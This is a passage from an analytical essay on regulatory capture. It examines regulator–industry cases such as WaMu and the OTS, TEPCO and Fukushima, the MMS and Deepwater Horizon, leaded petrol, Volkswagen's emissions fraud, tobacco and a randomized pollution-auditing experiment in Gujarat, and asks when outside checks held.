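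*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that from 2004 to 2008 examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly identified serious problems in Washington Mutual's lending, property appraisals, risk management and the securities it issued. Each time the OTS asked for corrections, the bank promised them but did not make them. The OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. It also resisted and sometimes obstructed the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank, which made it harder for a second regulator that might have acted to see the problems. The subcommittee wrote that the OTS had shown "an unusual amount of deference" to the bank's managers, as quoted by HousingWire.

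There is much less evidence of what WaMu did to bring this about. Its broken promises show that it wanted to keep lending as before and expected to get away with it. In an email, the director of the OTS once called WaMu's chief executive his largest constituent by assets, which suggests that he thought he should represent the bank. But the law required WaMu to pay the OTS fees, so paying them was not an attempt to win leniency, and the OTS could work out for itself how much it would lose in fees if WaMu left.

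The losses came in 2007 and 2008, as borrowers stopped repaying. Depositors withdrew their money, and on September 25, 2008, regulators closed WaMu and sold its business to JPMorgan Chase. It was the largest bank failure in US history. The deposit insurance fund lost nothing, but shareholders and many bondholders did. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that WaMu's bad and sometimes fraudulent mortgages had contributed to the wider financial crisis. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the OTS and divide its work among other agencies.

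The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes the agency's conduct as capture. The public-interest part of the test is unusually easy to meet here, because the agency's own examiners had written down what was wrong. But the case lacks any action by which the bank caused the leniency. If Congress funds a supervisor through fees from the firms it supervises and lets those firms leave, it should expect lenient supervision whether or not any firm asks for it. Bad design is therefore a better description than capture, and it suggests a more useful remedy than looking for culprits, which is to fund supervision in a way that does not depend on keeping the supervised bank happy.

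### TEPCO and Japan's nuclear regulators

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. It wanted to avoid new safety rules because they could interrupt its reactors' operation and help people suing to close them.

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inspected reactors and could have pressed TEPCO to protect the plant. NISA was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines.

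After the accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), the first independent commission it had chartered. Its ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers and a resident of the affected area. They held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, and surveyed plant workers and people who had lost their homes.

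The commission found that regulators would ask the power companies about their intentions before introducing a new rule. In the worst example, the Nuclear Safety Commission told the companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electrical power, which stops the pumps that cool a reactor. It then asked them to write the explanation of why planning was unnecessary. By 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power there. NISA also knew that TEPCO had made no preparations, but gave it no specific instructions.

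In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the plant, whose defences were designed for less than six. Managers asked for further study and put off any building work.

The evidence of intent is better than in the other cases because it covers both the company and its regulators. TEPCO worked through the power companies' trade association to fight new rules aggressively and drag out negotiations with regulators. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a "Manmade" Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) quotes the parliamentary commission's conclusion that regulatory officials had either intentionally postponed safety measures or made decisions according to their organisation's interests. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain documents after NISA failed to answer its requests. A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident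 (2026) quotes the parliamentary commission's finding that TEPCO's managers were "manipulative" and had great influence over their regulators.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's connection to the grid, and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In September 2012 Japan replaced its two nuclear regulators with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. Tougher standards took effect in 2013, and reactors had to meet them before they could restart.

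The parliamentary commission called NISA's relationship with TEPCO "regulatory capture", and its evidence largely supports this. Nobody disputed that preventing a meltdown was in the public interest, but the regulators repeatedly relaxed or postponed requirements. The industry sought these changes and supplied the reasoning for them.

TEPCO had its estimate three years before the wave came, so the commission was not relying only on hindsight. A tsunami of that size was rare and a high sea wall would have been expensive, but watertight rooms for the generators would have cost far less. A more serious objection is that the state wanted nuclear power for its own reasons, so some of the leniency would probably have existed without any pressure from the company. According to beSpacific's *Report*, the commission itself blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and traced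 the root causes to organisations and rules, not to the incompetence of particular people.

*Lessons From Fukushima* compares the parliamentary commission's investigation with three other major ones, and reports that whoever set up each investigation expected the others to be biased. This is a reason for some caution about the commission's wording, but its account of what the regulators and TEPCO knew does not depend on that wording. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to fully meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard.

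### Offshore drilling and the Minerals Management Service

BP and other oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico wanted permits quickly and with few conditions. Deepwater drilling is expensive by the day, and a company keeps paying while its rig sits idle for an inspection or another test.

They had to get those permits from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Interior Department. It could write the safety rules, inspect rigs and refuse to let a company drill. It also leased areas of seabed to the companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* reports that about 1,600 people did all this work.

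Law professor Peter Jan Honigsberg argues in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) was captured. He traces the problem to 1982, when Interior Secretary James Watt put revenue collection and safety regulation under the same agency. He writes that the MMS issued deep-water permits in breach of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions, and let companies draft rules to suit themselves. Interior's inspector general found that staff in the agency's Lake Charles office had accepted gifts from oil companies. Their manager said that inspectors and oil workers went skeet shooting together "all the time" (quoted in Time's *The Minerals Management Service*).

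The best evidence of what the industry intended is a safety rule it managed to delay. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service raised the idea of requiring every offshore operator to adopt a formal system for managing safety. The oil industry argued for a voluntary standard instead and wrote one. The agency accepted this for years and made such systems compulsory only in October 2010.

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded over BP's Macondo well on April 20, 2010. Eleven men died, and oil flowed for 87 days. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) puts the total at about 4.9 million barrels. The presidential commission on the spill said the "clear root cause" was a failure of management by the industry, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary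 Ken Salazar broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, saying that its missions conflicted.

Christopher Carrigan, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarise, disputes the charge of capture. In *Reform in Real Time* he shows that by 2010 politicians and the public had long been growing more eager for oil and gas production and less concerned about its safety. The spill interrupted that trend only briefly. If elected officials had wanted strict regulation and the MMS had refused to provide it, one would suspect the companies' influence. But Carrigan argues in *Captured by Disaster?* (2014) that officials who approved permits quickly were doing roughly what Congress, presidents and many voters had asked of them.

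Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, uses the Gulf spill, Fukushima and the financial crisis to challenge the idea that the MMS failed simply because it had too many jobs. An agency that both leases the seabed and regulates drilling has conflicting aims, but its staff can also share what they know about a company and a site. Splitting the agency ends that sharing and leaves the political demand for oil as strong as before. If Carrigan is right, Salazar addressed the wrong problem when he split the MMS.

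Carrigan's account explains the agency's general leniency better than the gifts do. Inspectors who went shooting with oil workers may have been poor inspectors, but nobody has connected those outings to the decisions that led to the explosion. His account is less convincing on the safety rule, where the industry had a clear aim and pursued it for almost two decades. Public enthusiasm for drilling does not settle the matter either, because oil companies spent money encouraging it. On balance, the evidence is too limited to conclude that the agency was captured. The MMS was weak largely because the people who directed it cared more about production than safety, and its design did little to protect safety from that preference.

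### Opioid distributors and the Drug Enforcement Administration

Drug distributors buy from manufacturers and deliver to pharmacies. US law requires them to guard against diversion, in which controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers reach people who have no medical need for them. In the 2010s, distributors wanted protection from sudden orders that could shut down a warehouse.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could issue an immediate suspension order, which barred a company, pharmacy or doctor from handling controlled drugs before any hearing. To do so, it had to find an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", a phrase the statute did not define.

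The DEA had almost stopped issuing immediate suspension orders before the industry persuaded Congress to restrict them. It issued 59 in the 2011 fiscal year and five in 2015, according to Medical Xpress (2019), partly because authorities had by then closed many "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioid prescriptions freely. But the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the agency's record and concluded that it had responded slowly to a rise in opioid use and diversion that began in the early 2000s (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement*, 2019).

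In April 2016 President Obama signed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. It defined an imminent danger as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse if the DEA did not suspend a company's registration. If a distributor sends a small-town pharmacy ten times as many pills as the town could plausibly need, the pills must still pass through a pharmacist, a patient and perhaps a dealer before they hurt anyone. The DEA may be sure that some will, but proving that the distributor poses an immediate threat is much harder than proving that its shipments are reckless. The Act also gave companies a chance to offer a plan for correcting their faults before an ordinary suspension or revocation (U.S. Congress, *114th Congress Public Law 145*).

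The industry clearly wanted the law, since the distributors' trade association had pushed for it for several years. Pharmaceutical Commerce, a trade publication, described its passage as an achievement for the association. Both houses passed the bill by unanimous consent, so no member objected and nobody had to record a vote. The National Law Review notes that the bill attracted little attention then and became the subject of a fierce dispute more than a year later. An industry would hope to win this way if few voters were paying attention, but the DEA's supporters in Congress did not try to stop the bill either.

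Opioids have contributed to more than 400,000 deaths in the United States since 2000. That figure doesn't measure the effect of the 2016 law, because it includes deaths from heroin and illegally made fentanyl, and many of the deaths occurred before 2016. The law also can't explain why suspensions collapsed between 2011 and 2015. At most, it made it harder for suspensions to recover, and nobody knows how many suspension orders the DEA would have issued without it.

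The distributors also had a fair reply to the inspector general. In Chain Drug Review's *HDA's statement on Inspector General's DEA report*, their association pointed out that the DEA itself sets the national production quotas for opioids and had repeatedly raised them. The DEA should explain why it blamed distributors for delivering pills whose production it had authorised.

The higher standard remained in force after the scandal. Critics of the law drafted an amendment, filed with the House Committee on Rules, under which the DEA would need to show only "a reasonably foreseeable risk" of an imminent threat. But in September 2019 the official text of the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2019) still carried a note that it had not been amended. The following month the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) applied what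 it called "an even higher threshold" for emergency suspensions and lifted a DEA order against a pharmacy that had been dispensing a medicine for opioid addiction. Lawsuits by states and local governments did more to discipline the distributors, and the three largest agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle them.

This is the strongest of the American cases on intent and action, and any capture here was of the corrosive kind. The West Virginia case shows why the public-interest part of the standard is harder to meet. A low threshold lets the DEA stop a reckless distributor quickly, but it also lets the agency cut off patients on a mistaken suspicion, so a legislator could honestly have wanted a clearer definition. The law therefore meets the standard in part. The DEA was slow in the years before the law mostly because it was weak, and the industry exploited that weakness but did not create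 it.

### How long correction took

Each delay in the table runs from when either the firm or the regulator had specific evidence of the danger to when somebody with authority ended the conduct or replaced the rule or agency that had allowed it. For the opioid law, the delay runs from when the law took effect.

Other starting dates would change the figures a good deal. The FAA did not learn of Boeing's simulator result before the first crash, so the period between the two crashes, less than five months, is a fairer measure of the agency's own delay. For the MMS, the 19 years are the time one safety rule took, and a reader who thinks that rule would not have prevented the blowout could reasonably count from a later date.

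| Case | Mechanism | Capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard? | Outcome of the check | Years from first warning to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing and the FAA | Delegated checking; Boeing withheld test results and played down MCAS | In part; mainly evasion | Restored late | 6 (simulator test in 2012 to grounding in 2019) |
| WaMu and the OTS | Fees from the largest client; trust in its promises | No; bad design | Restored late | 4 (examiners' findings in 2004 to closure in 2008) |
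| TEPCO and NISA | Industry resisted rules and supplied the reasons for not having them | Yes, the nearest of the five | Restored late | 6 (known tsunami risk in 2006 to new regulator in 2012) |
| Oil companies and the MMS | Political demand for production; voluntary standards in place of a rule | No; weakness and bad design | Restored late | 19 (safety proposal in 1991 to compulsory rule in 2010) |
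| Opioid distributors and the DEA | Congress raised the burden of proof at the industry's request | In part | Failed | No correction after 3½ (April 2016 to October 2019) |

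## Cases in which the check held or was repaired

Incumbents sometimes lose even when they have more money and better information than their critics. US truckers and airlines, the makers of leaded petrol, Volkswagen and the cigarette companies all resisted an outside check for years before it restrained them.

### Trucking and airlines

Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1935 and the airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938. Both agencies protected incumbents from competition, so ending the protection took either Congress or new leaders at the agencies.

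Gerald Ford, then leader of the House Republicans, stopped a 1971 plan to open trucking and the railroads to competition. Sam Peltzman, who worked on the plan, recalls in ProMarket that the timing had seemed right. The Penn Central, the largest railroad by revenue, had just filed for bankruptcy, and other railroads were heading toward it. The White House's political staff generally supported the plan, and opposition inside the committee was fading. But Ford did not want his members, who were in the minority, to face a very difficult vote.

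President Ford revived the plan in 1975. The economist Paul MacAvoy later told Peltzman that on his first day at the Council of Economic Advisers, Ford asked him for a bill within 18 months. Within five years, Congress had enacted every item on the 1971 agenda.

The cost of the old system had become easier to see, though the truckers were no worse at lobbying. Customers had been paying for it through freight rates, and few could have traced the extra cost to regulation. After the government took over the Penn Central and renamed it Conrail, Congress had to cover its losses with several billion dollars from the federal budget. Peltzman argues that once legislators tired of paying, the only realistic alternative was to let the railroads shrink and compete for profitable traffic.

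His account covers freight, and the airlines lost their protection in a different way. The Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so airlines in California and Texas set fares without its approval. At Senate hearings in 1975, Edward Kennedy compared them with the regulated airlines. Flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as flying a similar distance from Boston to Washington on a regulated airline. The regulated airlines had warned that competition would bring chaos, but the hearings gave legislators a working example to the contrary.

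Most large airlines still opposed deregulation. United, the biggest, supported it because it expected to gain from choosing its own routes. In 1977 President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, and Kahn began approving discount fares and new routes under the existing law. The Interstate Commerce Commission also began granting many more trucking licences. Because regulators were already letting rivals in, incumbents had less protection left to defend. Congress deregulated the airlines in October 1978, then trucking and the railroads in 1980. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984.

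Peltzman reports that after deregulation, transport prices fell and the railroads recovered. But this check was restored only after travellers had paid regulated fares for 40 years and shippers had paid regulated trucking rates for 45.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. GM began selling leaded petrol in February 1923 and formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey the next year to market it. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, reports that the US Public Health Service had asked whether the product might be a "serious menace" to health, and that GM's chief fuel researcher admitted he had no experimental data. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died of lead poisoning within a week, after hallucinations and violent fits. New York City, Philadelphia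 and New Jersey then banned sales of leaded petrol.

The industry recovered from this within 15 months. At a federal conference in May 1925, its executives insisted that only lead could prevent engine knock. Company papers show that they knew otherwise. GM had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend that it rated at least as highly as leaded gasoline. The Public Health Service then appointed six medical experts and gave them a few months to investigate. They estimated how much lead reached the street from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of it seemed to stay in the engine. In January 1926 they found "no good grounds" for a ban for the time being, but warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and said that the investigation must continue.

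The outside check on leaded petrol lapsed for about 40 years, while the industry paid for most of the research. Robert Kehoe, who led that research, was both a university professor and Ethyl's medical director. He taught that some lead in the body was natural and that blood lead levels below 80 micrograms per decilitre did not harm adults. Doctors used his threshold until 1980. The companies therefore had little need to win favours from health officials, who would find mostly industry-funded research when they looked up the science.

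The challenge came from scientists the industry did not fund. The geochemist Clair Patterson was using the lead in meteorites to work out the age of the earth when he found modern lead contaminating everything in his laboratory. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and favoured publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding, and university board members who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him, but he found other support and confirmed his result in Arctic ice. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that children whose teeth contained more lead did worse at school. An inquiry cleared him after a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating data, and so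 did a second inquiry, which a law firm representing Ethyl prompted in 1991.

The industry also lost GM as an ally. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three other exhaust pollutants by 90%. GM, which had introduced leaded petrol but sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962, wanted to do this with catalytic converters. Lead ruins them, so GM now needed filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. Oil companies challenged a federal rule that required stations to do so. In its 1974 ruling, published by Justia, the court observed that the companies' interest was financial and that refining petrol without lead was "neither difficult nor very expensive".

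The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was slower to limit lead in gasoline to protect health. It announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits, then proposed two versions, but it had adopted neither when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, went to court. In October 1973 judges gave the agency 30 days to decide. Its rule reduced lead over five years from about 2.2 grams a gallon to an average of 0.5.

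Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm caused by lead in petrol alone. Nobody could have met that test, because people also absorb lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell where it came from once it is in the blood. If a child's blood contains 15 micrograms each from food, paint and traffic, each source can look harmless alone. In 1974 a panel of three judges struck down the rule by two votes to one. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). It held that a law against substances that "will endanger" health lets an agency act on a significant risk before anyone proves the damage.

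The industry repeatedly tried to reverse the limits on lead in petrol. EDF (2011), an environmental group that took part in the dispute, lists attempts in 1978, 1982 and 1985. The 1982 attempt had the best prospects, because the Reagan administration was looking for rules to cut. That February, the EPA asked whether to relax the limits for all refiners or only for small ones (Whittemore, *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*). But a national health survey had measured blood lead from 1976 to 1980, and average levels had fallen in parallel with the lead in petrol (Bellinger and Bellinger). The agency ended up tightening the rule.

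In March 1985 the EPA cut the lead limit further, from 1.1 grams per leaded gallon to 0.1, starting in January 1986. EPA (1985) explained that refiners were using far more lead than it had predicted, partly because drivers were putting leaded petrol into 16% of the vehicles that needed unleaded. It expected the change to prevent almost a million cases of high blood lead by 1992. The Clean Air Act banned sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles from January 1, 1996, according to the Federal Register (1996).

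The average blood lead level of US children aged one to five fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to less than 5 by 1990, according to Our World in Data's *Many countries have achieved an impressive reduction in lead poisoning*. The government also banned lead paint in homes in 1978, so removing lead from petrol does not explain the whole fall. But levels also fell in other countries when they removed lead from petrol, and the European Environment Agency reports that children's blood lead fell in line with lead in the air.

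The check on leaded petrol was restored late, since sixty years passed between the 1925 conference and the 1985 decision. But the check held in the 1982 dispute, when the industry wanted to use more lead than the rule allowed and the EPA refused before the extra lead reached anyone. Defending a limit that was already lowering children's blood lead was easier than creating one had been.

### Volkswagen in California and in Germany

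From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Regulators could not discover this by repeating the test, because the cars passed it.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, uncovered Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident while trying to show European officials that diesels built to stricter American limits were clean. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could comply, which made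 it hard to blame the measuring equipment or the roads for the Volkswagens' high readings.

The group published the results in May 2014, and the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, began to investigate. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. It also recalled the cars for a software update, but California's engineers tested updated cars and found emissions were still too high. The board and the EPA then told the company they would not approve its 2016 diesels for sale. Volkswagen could no longer delay without losing a year's diesel sales. The company admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, paid $4.3 billion in US penalties, and agreed to a separate settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, largely to buy back or repair cars.

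Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars, most of them in Europe. European law had prohibited such software since 2007, and the European Commission's research centre had published road tests in 2011 in which diesel cars greatly exceeded emissions limits. Germany's vehicle authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, could have investigated but did not. It ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in October 2015, after the company confessed in America. A European Parliament inquiry found that no national authority in the EU had looked for such software before then.

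Germany had much more to lose than California. Its car industry employed about 800,000 people, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen. European car makers could also choose which country approved a model, and they paid the companies that tested it. This arrangement explains European officials' inaction about as well as capture does, and so does a vague legal exemption for software that protects the engine. Whichever mattered most, the Californian board was the better check because it had the same kind of evidence as European officials and no reason to protect Volkswagen.

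The check was restored late in Germany. Whether it was also late in the United States depends on how one measures the harm. Volkswagen had already sold nearly all the cars it was going to sell there with the software, so the check came too late to prevent most of the sales. But most of those cars were only a few years old, and the buyback prevented much of the pollution they would still have caused.

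### Tobacco

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. The cigarette companies responded in January 1954 with a statement in more than 400 American newspapers, promising to pay for research and cooperate with health officials. For the next four decades they funded scientists and publicity that made the question look unsettled. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

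The tobacco companies also had success in Congress. The surgeon general, the government's chief public-health doctor, reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. The following year Congress required a mild warning on each packet and barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other wording on it. The companies could then argue in court that smokers had known the risk. Smokers brought hundreds of lawsuits from 1954 onward, and for about 40 years the companies paid no damages. They told juries that nobody had forced the plaintiff to smoke, and they could afford to keep filing motions until the plaintiff ran out of money.

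The tobacco companies' tactics of blaming smokers and exhausting plaintiffs' funds stopped working in 1994. In May a paralegal's copies of Brown & Williamson's internal papers reached the press and showed that the company had privately considered nicotine addictive for decades. That month Mississippi sued the industry for what the state had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. The companies could hardly blame the state for smokers' choices, and they could not expect to exhaust its funds. More than 40 states eventually sued. After years of litigation, Minnesota forced the companies to hand over some 35 million pages of internal documents. Liggett, the smallest of the major firms, broke with the others by settling and conceding that smoking causes cancer.

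In November 1998, the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states, after the other four states had reached their own agreements. The companies promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and advertising aimed at young people, close the organizations that had run their research and publicity campaigns, and put their internal documents online.

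The 1998 tobacco settlement did not limit nicotine in cigarettes or give any federal agency power over tobacco. Congress had rejected a tougher national deal that June after heavy industry advertising. The Food and Drug Administration had tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had no authority to do so, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009. The states did not have to spend the settlement money on preventing smoking, and most spent little on it.

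Smokers paid for much of the settlement, because the companies immediately raised prices by about 45 cents a packet. The states also passed laws requiring manufacturers outside the agreement to set money aside, so that they could not undercut the companies inside it. This part of the deal fits Stigler's theory of regulation, because it gave the industry some protection from new competitors and gave the states a financial interest in continued cigarette sales.

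The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 24% in 1998 to about 11% in 2023. But it had already fallen from 42% in 1965, so the 1998 tobacco settlement explains only part of the later decline. Higher prices probably reduced smoking more than the advertising limits did. Smoking has killed millions of Americans since 1964, so the check was restored late and only in part.

### An experiment in honest auditing

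Volkswagen's European testers worked for the company they were testing. A regulator can fix this kind of conflict of interest before a scandal occurs, and researchers have measured the effects of such a fix in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. Auditors risked losing their licence for false reports, but the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, thought the reports so unreliable that it barely read them. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements.

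Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system. For the other half they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
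- Engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the re-checks found 59% of readings over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where someone inventing a reading would want it in order to pass without attracting attention.

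| Soot and dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also removed nearly 70% of the gap between the pollution levels auditors reported and those the re-checks found. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at factories under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors signing up.

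About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average discharge of 191 and a legal limit of 30. Most of the fall came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

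The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these factories had the most to fear from an honest report. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group also raise the estimated effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

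The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that this incentive mattered. The changes also depend on one another. A fixed fee does little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody re-checks can take a bribe.

The experiment gave more accurate information to a regulator that was prepared to use it. In the year before it began, the board had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less at Japan's nuclear agency, which knew about the tsunami risk and did nothing. Anyone designing similar audits of banks or AI developers would have to consider who will act on a bad report as well as who pays for the audit.

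### What recurred

| Case | Measurement from outside the industry | Second authority | Organised opponents | Forced disclosure | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking and airlines | Fares within California and Texas | President and Congress | Consumer groups, economists, United | Little | Railroad bankruptcies, inflation |
| Leaded petrol | Patterson, Needleman, the blood survey | Courts | Environmental groups; car makers, for their own reasons | Little | None at the time of the limits |
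| Volkswagen | Road tests | California, while Germany did nothing | A small research group | None before the confession | None before the confession |
| Tobacco | Studies of smokers from 1950 | State governments | State attorneys general and trial lawyers | 35 million pages | The 1994 leak |

Every case in the table involved outside measurement. It cost little compared with the sums at stake, and it meant the industry could no longer decide what officials knew. But it was never enough by itself. The tobacco settlement came nearly half a century after the first cancer studies, and Europe had road tests four years before any of its regulators acted on Volkswagen.

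When a regulator would not act, the most common remedy was for a second authority to step in. This works only if the second authority can act without the first one's help, as California could. By contrast, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation needed access to examine Washington Mutual more closely, and the bank's main supervisor resisted giving it. A second authority can also undo a good decision. Judges came within one vote of ending the limits on lead, and the Supreme Court stopped the Food and Drug Administration from regulating cigarettes.

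The opponents were mostly organised bodies that already had a budget and a reason to fight, such as state governments, environmental groups and other companies. They were rarely the scattered consumers whom Olson and Stigler expected to stay quiet. In three of the four cases, a major firm also broke with its industry or stopped needing the industry's product. United wanted routes, GM wanted unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, and Liggett wanted to survive the lawsuits. Opponents have no such opening when all of an industry's members gain from the same conduct, so unity makes an industry harder to restrain than wealth alone does.

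Courts mattered most where the case depended on what a company had known. Through ordinary discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, Minnesota obtained evidence of this that four decades of official reports had not provided. In the lead case, a court helped by setting a deadline for an agency that kept postponing its decision.

Crises seem to matter less than people think. Public attention can weaken an industry's hold on officials, but the refinery deaths of 1924 were front-page news around the world, and within 15 months a federal panel had allowed the industry to carry on. Its critics then had no measurements of their own, no agency with power over petrol, and no rival industry on their side. By the 1970s they had all three and won without a disaster.

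## How often checks hold: the counts and their limits

Of the nine checks in the cases above, eight came too late to prevent most of the harm and one failed. That result is to be expected, because inquiries mostly follow disasters and these cases became known because of the harm. They therefore can't show how often outside checks hold.

People rarely write reports about checks that held, because there is nothing to explain. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. Her decision became famous only because the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it.

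Some failures go unrecorded too. American air travellers paid regulated fares for 40 years, and no disaster prompted an inquiry into the fares. An industry's influence is hardest to see when officials never propose a rule. Suppose an agency's staff believe that workers need a stricter limit on a solvent, but they work on something else because they expect the manufacturers to sue and the manufacturers' allies in the legislature to cut the agency's budget. A researcher will find no proposal, comments or vote, and the manufacturers may not have done anything.

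In the 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only decisions overlook the power to keep an issue from being decided at all. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda from issues that never arise because existing institutions and habits favour some interests. For Carpenter and Moss, only covert control could count as capture, because capture requires action by the industry. But the public goes unprotected in both cases, and neither appears in a list of disputes.

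### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Researchers can at least avoid choosing their cases by outcome. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) sampled the issues American lobbyists were working on. They drew organisations from the disclosure reports that lobbyists file with Congress, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on, which produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid's payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

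After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. The synopsis of the book by Baumgartner and colleagues describes this as 60% of lobbying campaigns failing to change policy. That description understates the lobbyists' success, because many of them wanted to prevent a change and did.

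Money hardly predicted who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got the outcome it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Baumgartner and colleagues compared eight kinds of resource, including former officials on the payroll and allies in government. For each kind, the side with more of it won on between 45% and 56% of issues, close to the 50% expected by chance.

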